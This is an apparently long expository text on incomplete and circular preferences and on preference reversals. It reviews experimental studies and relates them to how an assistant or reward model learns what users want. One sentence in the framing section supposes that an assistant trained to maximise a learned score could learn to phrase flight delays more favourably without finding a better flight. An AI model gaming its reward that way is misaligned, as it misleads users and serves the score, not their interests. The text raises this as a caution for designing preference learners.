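A single utility function ranks every pair, so it cannot represent a user who is unable to compare two flights. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and later authors, including Dubra and colleagues, extended the result. The user then has a set U of utility functions, and

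A ≽ B exactly when, for every u in U, the average of u is at least as high for A as for B.

If the utility functions rank two options differently, the user cannot rank them. The user's preferences are still transitive, because if every function ranks A above B and B above C, every function also ranks A above C.

A user might give departure time a weight of 0.2 but be unable to decide how to divide the remaining 0.8 between price and duration. Any weight for price from 0.2 to 0.6 seems reasonable to them. As with regret, checking the two ends of the range is enough.

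| Flight | Utility if price has weight 0.2 | Utility if price has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| B at $400 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B at $390 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| B at $320 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 |

This user prefers A to C but cannot rank B at $400 against either. A $10 discount improves B under every utility function, but the user still cannot rank it against A, as in the small-improvement test. If A and B were exactly tied, a $1 discount would make the user prefer B, but here the discount must exceed $73.

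Truman Bewley's version has a single utility function and a set of probabilities, and a person prefers one option to another only if its average utility is higher under every probability in the set. The wedding guest gave ticket B an average utility of 0.87, and ticket A's average utility equals its chance of being on time. If the guest can only narrow that chance to between 70 and 90 percent, they cannot rank the tickets. Whether a user is unsure of the probabilities or the utilities matters to an assistant, because it can look up how often flight A is late but not what three hours are worth to the user.

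In Nielsen and Rigotti's data, most of the incompleteness came from tastes. Among people unsure how likely a verb was, 43 percent answered "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36 percent of those who were sure. When new participants learned the exact probability, 37 percent gave that answer at least once, about the same share as in the main sample.

Unclear beliefs can also produce incompleteness. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, asked people to choose between a bet on a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of colours and a lottery with a known chance of winning. People could also let a random draw decide, and some did so over a range of known chances. Someone with complete preferences might do this to hedge against the unknown odds, but would then be willing to pay for the random draw. Cettolin and Riedl therefore treated unwillingness to pay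 anything as the sign of incompleteness. About half of the participants behaved as Bewley's theory predicts, and neither mistakes nor intransitive indifference could explain the pattern.

*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) describes an experiment with bets on which of two shapes was larger. Everyone wants to win the prize, so any difficulty in choosing cannot come from tastes. For each shape, participants stated the known chance of winning the prize that they considered as good as a bet on that shape, and they could give a range instead of a number. They also chose between the two bets or mixed them. Someone might state 45 to 55 percent for both shapes and then mix evenly. Halevy and colleagues prove that this combination of answers contradicts expected utility and even very general models in which people have complete preferences and like to hedge. Many choices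 in the experiment fit expected utility, but those that didn't were often inconsistent with the general models too.

Halevy and colleagues also criticise Nielsen and Rigotti's method because it does not guarantee that people do best by answering truthfully and does not let them ask for a random draw. The three experiments use different tests, so their percentages are not comparable, but all find people who cannot rank some of their options.

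### The user's doubt and the learner's

The range of weights from 0.2 to 0.6 could also represent the assistant's uncertainty when it has not asked enough questions, as it does in the minimax regret method. More answers will narrow the range if the user has a definite weight, such as 0.5, and therefore a complete ranking, but a user who is torn between 0.2 and 0.6 has no such ranking for the assistant to learn.

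A learner that assumes the user has a single utility function will fit one even when the user doesn't. Suppose this torn user flips a coin whenever the assistant makes them choose between A and B. After a few hundred answers, the assistant infers with high confidence that A and B are equally good. That is true only if price has a weight of about 0.36, so the assistant settles on that weight even though the user is unsure of it. It then predicts that B at $350 is clearly better than A, by 0.73 to 0.64. But at a weight of 0.6, which the user considers just as reasonable, A is still ahead by 0.62 to 0.55.

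In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that when a system forces a person to choose between incomparable options, the person may choose differently the next time and so look irrational to the system. They also show that, when people are imperfectly rational, a system has reason to stay under human supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about what they want. They propose representing the learner's uncertainty separately from the incompleteness of the person's preferences.

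For the flight assistant, this means estimating both ends of the user's range instead of a single weight, which it can do by offering discounts. If the user starts to choose B over A without hesitation only at around $327, the top of the range is about 0.6. Discounts on A would reveal the bottom in the same way. More answers reduce the uncertainty about where the range lies, but they don't make the range narrower.

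### Letting people report indecision

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models indecision within one person who has several priorities, each with a weight. Its main examples are moral choices, such as whether a runaway trolley should spare the person's mother or a thousand strangers. The model adds up the evidence for each option separately, then combines the two sums into a total. If the total is too small, the person is indifferent. If the total is large enough but the difference between the two sums is too small a share of it, the person is conflicted.

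The table applies this to flights, with weights of 0.4 for price, 0.4 for duration and 0.2 for departure time. With both thresholds set at 0.25, the total must be at least 0.25 and the lead must be at least a quarter of the total.

| Pair | Evidence for A | Evidence for the other flight | Total | Lead | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and its copy at $306 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.012 | Indifferent |
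| A and B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.04 | Conflicted |
| A and C | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.24 | Prefers A |

An additive utility function keeps only the lead, so it treats the copy of A and flight B as the same kind of near-tie. The model is also closely related to sets of utilities. A lead of at least a quarter of the total means one side has at least 5/3 as much evidence as the other. This is equivalent to requiring every utility to agree when each attribute's weight can range from its stated value to 5/3 of that value. In the worst case for a flight, its disadvantages get the highest weights and its advantages get the lowest.

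To see whether people feel such conflict, Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of 20 interviews in which each participant talked through three comparisons about who should receive a donated kidney. They found hesitation, back-and-forth reasoning or other signs of indecision in 18 of the 20.

They then simulated what happens when a learner forces such people to choose. The task was to select one of five candidates described by five features, and the learner had to find the weight the person gave each feature. The learner assumed Bradley–Terry answers throughout, but the simulated people settled their undecided cases in other ways. Flanigan and Si repeated the simulation with 40 random sets of weights.

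| How the person settles undecided cases | Average utility lost | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Goes by the most important feature that decides the matter alone | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are percentages of the typical gap between the best and worst candidate, and the largest losses are percentages of the widest possible gap. On average, the learner still chose well. Its estimates of the weights were much less reliable, with errors of 14 to 24 percent of the maximum. When people favoured candidates like themselves, the learned weights usually shifted towards those people's own features, and so included a bias that was not part of their priorities.

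Flanigan and Si also gave the simulated people a way to report indecision. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports needed about 25 questions to bring its total error in the weights below 0.05. After 100 questions its error was 0.014. A learner that forced choices had an error of 0.16, even though the simulated people settled every undecided case exactly as it assumed. A learner that let people decline but discarded those questions had the largest error, 0.34. Separate buttons for "equal" and "conflicted" were almost no better than a single "cannot decide" button.

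When a user cannot decide, the learner can infer that the evidence is nearly balanced. Suppose the assistant knows that price has a weight between 0.2 and 0.6, and asks the flight user to choose between A and B. A forced answer only shows whether the weight is above or below 0.36. If the user can also answer "cannot decide", with a threshold of 0.25 and no noise, "B" means a weight below 0.26, "cannot decide" means 0.26 to 0.46, and "A" means a weight above 0.46. If all weights are equally likely at first, the remaining range is 0.16 wide on average when "cannot decide" is allowed, compared with 0.21 after a forced choice.

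The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si warn that real people may say they are undecided to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the benefit may be smaller when the learner does not select its own questions. The benefit also depends on how often people are undecided. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants were undecided about simple gambles only 3 percent of the time, which leaves little to gain. In the kidney-allocation experiments that Flanigan and Si cite, participants often used an option to report indecision.

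## When choices run in a circle

A user may prefer one flight to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. They can choose between any two of these flights but can't rank all three. Their preferences violate transitivity, so no utility function can represent them. Someone could also exploit this user by repeatedly charging a small fee to swap their flight for the one they prefer to it, which is known as the money pump argument.

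Psychologists have argued since 1969 about whether people really have circular preferences. The question is hard to settle because people who answer carelessly or change their minds also sometimes choose in a circle.

### Ignoring small differences

A sensible rule for choosing flights can lead to circular choices. Suppose a user takes the shorter of two flights if it saves more than 30 minutes, and otherwise takes the cheaper one.

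| Flight | Duration | Price |
|---|---|---|
| H | 3 h 00 min | $240 |
| J | 3 h 20 min | $220 |
| K | 3 h 40 min | $200 |

The user prefers J to H because J is cheaper and the 20-minute difference is too small to matter. They prefer K to J for the same reason. But H is 40 minutes shorter than K, so they prefer H to K.

This rule is a lexicographic semiorder. It gives one attribute priority, like a lexicographic preference, but ignores differences in it below a threshold, like a semiorder. The rule makes most sense when measurements of that attribute are unreliable. For example, an employer might ignore a three-point gap between two applicants' IQ scores and hire the one with more experience.

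Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to catch people using this rule.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the 1/24 difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. He expected the same people to notice the larger difference between a and e and choose the gamble with the better chance.

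Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a pretest, and eight showed this pattern. Those eight came back for five weekly sessions and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that the students would not remember their earlier answers. After each session, the students played one of their chosen gambles for money.

One of the eight chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but chose e over a 85 percent of the time. Tversky judged that the choices of five of the eight were significantly intransitive. All the violations were in the predicted direction, which random errors would not explain. In an interview afterwards, one participant described using almost exactly the rule above, but did not think it would lead to intransitive choices.

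How often choices ran in a circle depended on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pretest pattern with the original gambles, 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and 8 did when he made the steps between prizes smaller.

A second experiment used fictional college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky used a pretest to select 15 of 36 students, then gave them new profiles spaced to fit each student's apparent threshold. About 31 percent of the triples of applicants produced a circle, compared with the 20 percent expected if the students' underlying choice probabilities were transitive. But Tversky told the students that ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which may have encouraged them to use the rule.

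### Weighing differences unequally

People can also choose in a circle without ignoring anything. In Tversky's additive difference model, a person compares two options one attribute at a time, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. The person prefers x to y if

Σ φᵢ(uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ)) > 0,

where uᵢ gives the value of a level of attribute i and φᵢ converts a difference in value into an advantage. An equal difference in the other direction is an equally large disadvantage, so φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ).

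Suppose that saving a dollar counts for 1 point and saving m minutes counts for m²/30 points. Between H and J, the $20 saving is worth 20 points and the 20 minutes are worth about 13, so the user prefers J to H. J and K differ by the same amounts, so the user prefers K to J. Between H and K, the $40 saving is worth 40 points but the 40 minutes are worth about 53, so the user prefers H to K. Cutting the duration from 3 h 40 min to 3 hours is worth twice as much here as the two 20-minute cuts together, whereas in an additive utility function the two would be worth the same.

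Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, the model gives transitive preferences only if every φᵢ is a straight line, in which case it reduces to an additive utility function. With two attributes, the functions can be curved, but only if they have the same curve apart from a change of units. For example, if dollars also counted by their square, comparing the unsquared amounts would give the same answer, so there would be no circles. An assistant that compares flights on price, duration and departure time should therefore expect a circle somewhere if its user follows this model and any of the three functions is curved.

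Tversky suggested that people are more likely to judge each option as a whole when they see one complete option at a time, and more likely to weigh differences when they see the options compared attribute by attribute. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that support this. Some people chose in circles, but choices were much more often transitive when the display made it easier to combine the attributes of each option. An assistant that lists flights in a table with one column per attribute may therefore cause some of the circular choices it records.

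### One wavering user or three steady ones

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Tversky counted an option as preferred if a person chose it more than half the time. The corresponding form of transitivity, called weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if a person chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, they also choose a over c at least half the time. A person with a fixed ranking satisfies it if they make mistakes less than half the time on every pair.

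But someone who switches between rankings can violate this condition even if each ranking is transitive. Suppose a user travels alone, with children and for work equally often, and ranks flights a, b and c differently for each kind of trip.

| Trip | Ranking | a or b? | b or c? | c or a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | a, b, c | a | b | a |
| With children | b, c, a | b | b | c |
| For work | c, a, b | a | c | c |
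| Majority | none | a (2/3) | b (2/3) | c (2/3) |

The user never has a circular preference, but an assistant that doesn't know the purpose of each trip sees one. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a similar case, in which a dissertation adviser always picks the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings, so her choices form a circle over the term, although on any one day she ranks the places by distance, and that ranking cannot be circular.

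Three users who each hold one of these rankings all the time would give the same totals. A majority can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a even if every voter has a transitive ranking, a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Reward models for chatbots usually combine choices from many people, so a circle in their data may not exist in any one person's preferences. To tell the cases apart, a learner has to record who gave each answer and when.

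The triangle inequality allows for switching. Write P(a, b) for the probability of choosing a over b. The condition is

P(a, b) + P(b, c) − P(a, c) ≤ 1.

In a forced choice, P(a, c) = 1 − P(c, a), so this is the same as P(a, b) + P(b, c) + P(c, a) ≤ 2. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so the average number of agreements over any mixture of rankings can't exceed two either. In the example, the three probabilities add to exactly 2, so the user satisfies the triangle inequality despite violating weak stochastic transitivity.

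Choices can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity even though no mixture of rankings can produce them. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser, who chooses a over b 90 percent of the time, b over c 90 percent and a over c 70 percent. Someone who switched between rankings would have to choose a over c at least 80 percent of the time, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

When choices are forced and there are at most five options, satisfying the triangle inequality for every triple is also enough for some mixture of rankings to fit the probabilities. With more options, other conditions must hold too.

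### Reanalysing Tversky's data

The first challenge to Tversky's result concerned the statistics. When someone's answers violate weak stochastic transitivity, some of the closest probabilities that satisfy it are exactly one half. This puts them on the boundary of what the condition allows, where the standard significance test is not valid. Using a corrected test, Falmagne and Iverson (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, found that only one of the eight participants violated the condition significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues counted fewer than 25 citations of this correction in 20 years, compared with more than 600 of Tversky's paper.

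Regenwetter and colleagues then tested whether mixtures of rankings could explain the data. The choices of six of the eight participants violated the triangle inequality, but they counted only one violation as statistically significant (p = 0.01), with another borderline (p = 0.05). Since Tversky had selected the eight from 18 volunteers as the most likely to choose in circles, they argued that the one significant violation might be due to chance.

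They also repeated the experiment with 18 students and no pretest. The students chose between versions of Tversky's gambles with prizes of $22.40 to $28.00, between gambles with equal average payouts, and between gambles for prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Each student compared each pair 20 times. Of the 54 sets of answers, only two violated the triangle inequality significantly, both from the same student. Chance alone would produce about three violations at the 5 percent level.

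The test was reasonably sensitive. In simulations, it detected 77 percent of 1,000 sets of probabilities that no mixture of rankings could produce. But Regenwetter and colleagues drew those sets at random from all the possible ones, so this average does not show how well the test detects someone whose choices are only slightly circular.

### Errors and changes of mind

A learner can't conclude much about transitivity from how often a user chooses each option. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, shows this with two examples.

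In the first, someone always prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but makes mistakes on 10 percent of choices between X and Y, 10 percent between Y and Z, and 30 percent between X and Z. This person's choices violate the triangle inequality despite a fixed, transitive ranking. The choice probabilities match those of Regenwetter and colleagues' second adviser, whose rationality they thought was open to question.

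In the second example, a person prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X for a third of the time. For another third, all three preferences are reversed. For the remaining third, the person ranks X first, Y second and Z third. Overall, the person chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and X over Z with probability 2/3 each. Both conditions hold, although the person's preferences are circular two thirds of the time.

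Birnbaum's true-and-error model uses the pattern of a person's answers to separate circular preferences from errors. The experimenter asks each question twice in a short session and assumes that true preferences don't change within it, so any change of answer must be an error. If a person makes an error with probability e each time, their two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). For example, if 18 percent of answers change, the error rate is 10 percent. Three pairs of options allow eight combinations of preferences, two of them circular, and the model estimates how common each combination is after allowing for errors.

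Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, applied this method to choices that 100 people had made between 33 pairs of gambles, formed from 11 sets of three. In one set, each gamble gave equal chances of three prizes in pounds:

- X: 15, 15 or 3
- Y: 10, 10 or 10
- Z: 27, 5 or 5

X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always chose the gamble more likely to pay more would prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Nobody showed this pattern both times, but 26 people showed the opposite circle both times, preferring Y to X, X to Z and Z to Y. An estimated 51 percent of participants had those opposite preferences, according to the model, with a confidence interval from 40 to 62 percent.

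Three of the 11 sets gave convincing evidence of the opposite circle, and its average across all the sets was 18 percent. The estimate of 51 percent is less certain than its interval suggests, because the model fitted that set of answers poorly. Participants also ranked the gambles between the two rounds of choices, which may have changed their preferences.

To test whether individuals consistently chose in circles, Birnbaum had 22 people answer each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least some of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences had changed between sessions. For 21 of the 22, answers tended to differ more between sessions further apart. This pattern conflicts with the assumption in Regenwetter and colleagues' test that a person's answers are independent draws from probabilities that stay the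 same.

The true-and-error model makes assumptions of its own. If someone misreads a gamble the same way twice in a session, the model counts the repeated mistake as a true preference.

### Predicting the circles

If a user's choices run in a circle because the user compares attributes, those choices should follow a regular pattern. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, tested this by fitting simplified versions of Tversky's two models to data from the original experiment and four repetitions of it. In their version of the additive difference model, the strength of a preference for the larger prize changes linearly with the number of steps between two gambles, and a logistic function converts this strength into a probability.

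For the participant whose circle appears above, the fitted strength is 2.52 − 0.98 × steps. The table compares this formula's predictions with how often the participant chose the larger prize, averaged over pairs the same number of steps apart.

| Steps apart | Strength of preference | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 82% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | −0.42 | 40% | 43% |
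| 4 | −1.40 | 20% | 15% |

Two parameters therefore account for this participant's choices between all ten pairs.

Across the five experiments, Ranyard and colleagues compared these models with several transitive ones, using Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than another. They had choices for 90 of the 116 participants, since the other 26 had not continued past a pretest. The best-supported model violated both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality for 26 people, and only weak stochastic transitivity for another 15. These 41 people make up 35 percent of the 116. Regenwetter and colleagues' students fit the earlier conclusion better. The best-supported model violated only weak stochastic transitivity for four of the 18, and it violated both conditions for none of them.

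Predicting from people's other choices who will choose in circles gives stronger evidence of circular preferences than showing that a circular model fits the data well. Ranyard and colleagues used pretests or separate sets of choices to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity. The main data strongly supported a circular model for 20 of the 29 people they expected to violate it, but for only 5 of the other 31. Pure carelessness would not make the same people choose in circles in both sets of data.

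Most of these people also seemed to weigh small differences rather than ignore them. When Ranyard and colleagues compared the two models of circular choice, the data favored the additive difference model for 31 people and the threshold model for four, and were inconclusive for six. A model that ignores differences below a threshold would therefore be wrong for most of them.

Switching between rankings could still cause violations of weak stochastic transitivity, and unequal errors could still cause violations of the triangle inequality. Ranyard and colleagues did not fit a model that allows both switching and unequal errors, so their comparison can't rule out a combination.

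### Using response times

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to try to exclude both explanations. As in the Zurich experiment, they inferred that a person prefers x to y on average if the person chooses x at least as often as y within every time limit.

The same reasoning applies to users who switch between rankings. Suppose a user has a different utility function for each kind of trip. Under each function, the utility differences a − b, b − c and c − a add up to zero, so their averages over trips do too. The three averages therefore can't all be positive. If response times show that all three averages are positive, no mixture of utility functions with noise that averages out to zero can explain the choices.

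Two participants in one of the data sets show the difference this makes.

| Participant | First choice in the circle | Second | Third | Do response times confirm the circle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 55% | 80% | 60% | No |
| 27 | 65% | 90% | 60% | Yes |

Both violate weak stochastic transitivity. For participant 26, however, response times do not settle the third preference, so the circle could be due to noise.

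The first data set came from 60 people who chose between 20 pairs of lotteries, 12 times under each of four conditions. The second came from 30 people in a brain scanner, who chose between 10 pairs 20 times each. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues looked at every loop of lotteries that a circular preference could follow.

| Average per person | 60-person data | 30-person data |
|---|---|---|
| Loops that violate weak stochastic transitivity | 20.8% | 15.4% |
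| Loops where response times reveal every preference | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Circular preferences among those revealed loops | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Violations of weak stochastic transitivity confirmed as circular | 19.2% | 39.6% |

The third row is the main estimate, and it would be zero if noise caused all the apparent circles. The number of confirmed circles is a lower limit, because the method leaves a loop undecided if even one of its preferences is unclear. The rates varied between people, from 2 to 40 percent of revealed loops in the first data set and from 0 to 50 percent in the second.

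The conclusion depends on why people answer quickly. If they choose a large prize because it catches their eye, before considering the odds, the method counts that reaction as part of their preference. An assistant designed to learn what users would choose after more thought might not count it.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of weak stochastic transitivity | One fixed ranking with errors less than half the time | Switching between rankings; pooling several people |
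| Violation of the triangle inequality | Any mixture of rankings without errors | One ranking with more errors on some pairs |
| Circles that persist when questions are repeated within a session | Any mixture of rankings with independent errors | Repeating the same mistake; changing preferences within a session |
| Better fit of a circular model | Nothing by itself, but it favours circles over the transitive models in the comparison | Transitive models outside the comparison |
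| Circles confirmed by response times | Any mixture of utility functions with noise that averages out to zero | Fast answers for reasons other than strength of preference |

For the first three rows, the violation also has to be too large to be due to chance. Choices can meet the first two conditions and still be intransitive, because circles in opposite directions can cancel out.

The newer methods rely on different assumptions, but all of them detect circular preferences in some people. The results do not show how common such preferences are in ordinary purchases, because researchers chose most of the gambles expecting them to produce circles. A user comparing a cheap flight with one that is better in every other way faces a different kind of choice.

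### Scoring pairs instead of options

A learner can represent circular preferences by scoring pairs of options instead of single options. The score s(A, B) measures how strongly the user prefers A to B, and the probability of choosing A is σ(s(A, B)), where σ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry model. Reversing the order must reverse the sign, so s(B, A) = −s(A, B), which makes s skew-symmetric. Tversky's additive difference model is one example. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that regret theory, in which people consider how they would feel about missing out on the other option, also fits this form.

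A neural network can take two chatbot replies as input and output a score f(A, B). The score may depend on which reply comes first, but using (f(A, B) − f(B, A))/2 instead removes this effect. The disadvantage is that the network has to process every pair of replies.

A cheaper method gives each reply a pair of coordinates and calculates

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

The network then processes each reply only once. If the second coordinate is always 1, the score is a₁ − b₁, a difference between two utilities, so the Bradley–Terry model is a special case. If three replies are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.89, each beats the next with a score of 0.69, or a probability of 2/3. These are exactly the circular preferences for which the Bradley–Terry model could only predict an even split on every pair. More pairs of coordinates can represent more complicated patterns.

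### Choosing when nothing is best

When preferences are circular, the learner cannot simply return the option with the highest score. Suppose people choose between three replies as follows.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| B | 10% | – | 60% | 35% |
| C | 70% | 40% | – | 55% |

If each pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks A first because A has the most wins, even though people prefer C to A 70 percent of the time. Whichever reply the chatbot always gives, there is another that most people would prefer.

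Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats this as a game. Two players each submit a reply, and the one whose reply people prefer wins. The learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy. In this example, the equilibrium is to give A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7. Against A, this mixture wins 1/7 × 50 + 2/7 × 10 + 4/7 × 70 = 50 percent of the time, counting A against itself as an even split. It also wins 50 percent of the time against B and against C, so no reply beats the mixture more than half the time.

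A has the highest average but the smallest share of the mixture. Giving A more often would mean losing more often to C, the rival that matters most when the opponent can choose its reply. Against an opponent that picked B or C at random, A would be the best choice.

If one reply beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium is to give that reply every time. That reply can also differ from the Bradley–Terry choice. Suppose A beats both B and C 51 percent of the time, and B beats C 99 percent of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks B first, because B wins far more often in total. The equilibrium always gives A, even though A leads B by only two percentage points and a few more answers could reverse that lead.

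In practice, a chatbot learns this strategy by playing against versions of itself. If it learned only to beat its latest version, it could cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Munos and colleagues' method therefore compares the chatbot's replies with those of a blend of its current and original behaviour. The method also penalises moving away from the original behaviour, so the result is an equilibrium of a slightly different game.

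Randomising makes less sense for the flight assistant, which has to book one ticket. If the user's preferences between H, J and K are truly circular, the user will prefer another flight to whichever one the assistant books, and picking at random doesn't change that. If the circle comes from different kinds of trip, the equilibrium chooses each flight with probability 1/3, so the user gets their favourite only a third of the time. An assistant that asks whether the user is travelling with children can book the favourite every time. The same applies if the circle comes from combining three users with different rankings. In all these cases, a pair score records the circle accurately but doesn't show what caused it.

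Pairwise scores have improved predictions in some tests. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) compared the coordinate method with a Bradley–Terry reward model. The coordinate method could learn circular preferences, on which Bradley–Terry did no better than guessing. It also predicted the preferred reply more accurately on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But each RewardBench question has one preferred and one rejected reply, and two replies cannot form a circle. The improvement on RewardBench must come from something else, such as the model's greater flexibility, so it is not evidence that people's preferences between chatbot replies are circular.

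## When the answer depends on the question

A learner that scores pairs of flights instead of single flights can record circular preferences, but like the axioms, it still assumes that the user has a single preference relation. It also assumes that every fair way of asking reveals that same relation, which psychologists call procedure invariance. An assistant relies on procedure invariance whenever it combines different kinds of answers, such as choices between flights and the highest price the user would pay for each. The assistant also assumes that the user will respond the same way to two equivalent descriptions of a flight, and that adding a third flight to the menu will not change the user's choice between the other two. People have violated all these assumptions in experiments.

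### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between paired bets, one fairly safe and the other a long shot, and later put a price on each bet separately. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give the details of one pair.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average payout |
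|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 97% | $4 | $1.00 | $3.85 |
| Long shot | 31% | $16 | $1.50 | $3.93 |

Someone who prefers the safe bet to the long shot should ask more money to give it up. But in the first experiment, 127 of 173 students asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward. If they adjust too little, a $16 prize affects the price more than the choice.

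Economists suspected that the students had too little reason to think carefully. Grether and Plott (1979) repeated the experiment with real money in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. People who chose the safe bet still priced the long shot higher about 70 percent of the time, while those who chose the long shot priced the safe bet higher only 13 percent of the time. In *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024) made it easier or harder for people to remember the other bet while pricing one. The reversal rate did not change in the way they had predicted.

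Suppose a user chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. This could be a circular preference, since the user seems to prefer the long shot to $4, $4 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sure amount. Only about 10 percent of the reversals were circular. In most of the others, people chose the sure amount over the long shot, although they had priced the long shot higher.

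A utility function fitted to this user's choice would describe someone who gives up a little average payout for safety. One fitted to the $5 price would describe someone who enjoys risk, because the long shot pays only $3.93 on average. If the learner pools both kinds of answer, its conclusion depends on how many questions of each kind it asked.

The problem also occurs when language models replace people. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment with 25,920 calls to four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often chose the safer bet but put a higher value on the riskier one.

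Chatbot developers similarly choose between asking people to rate each reply and asking them to compare two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of replies and checked whether the ratings implied the same winner as the comparison.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% |
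| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Some of this disagreement comes from differences between people, since annotators often disagreed even when they all compared the same two replies. The format had a clearer effect when Bansal and colleagues evaluated finished systems. They built two chatbots that each generated 64 replies and returned the one a reward model scored highest. One chatbot's reward model had learned from comparisons and the other's from ratings. When people compared replies, the comparison-based chatbot beat a reference system 45.1 percent of the time and the ratings-based one 39.2 percent. When people rated replies instead, the ratings-based chatbot did slightly better.

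### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read the same outcomes described as deaths.

| Description | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | Saves 200 | 1/3 chance of saving 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
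| Deaths | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

The programmes are the same in both rows. If the two groups were alike, at least half of all people would choose the certain programme under one description and the risky one under the other. No utility function that depends only on the number of survivors can represent those people's choices.

If a learner is trained on the pooled choices of both groups without the wording, 47 percent of those choices are for the certain programme. The learner then scores the two programmes as almost equally good, although each description produced a large majority. If the training data includes the wording, the learner can fit both groups by giving the same programme two scores, one for each description. An assistant trained to maximise such a score might learn to write "on time on 80 percent of days" instead of "late on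 20 percent of days", without finding the user a better flight.

This framing effect has replicated well, though it is often smaller than in the original experiment. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the disease problem across 36 samples in *Investigating variation in replicability* and found an effect about half as large. One objection was that "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200, but the effect remained when Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson tested more precise wording in *Exactly* (2013). Another is that the certain programme's description leaves out the other 400 people, while the risky programme's covers everyone. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* reports that the effect survives when both descriptions are complete, but that incomplete or mismatched descriptions can change its size and direction.

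Replication counts need careful reading. FORRT's replication database lists four successful replications of *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), but the one by Litovsky and colleagues studied how people value information they own, so it provides little evidence about the disease problem.

### A third option that nobody wants

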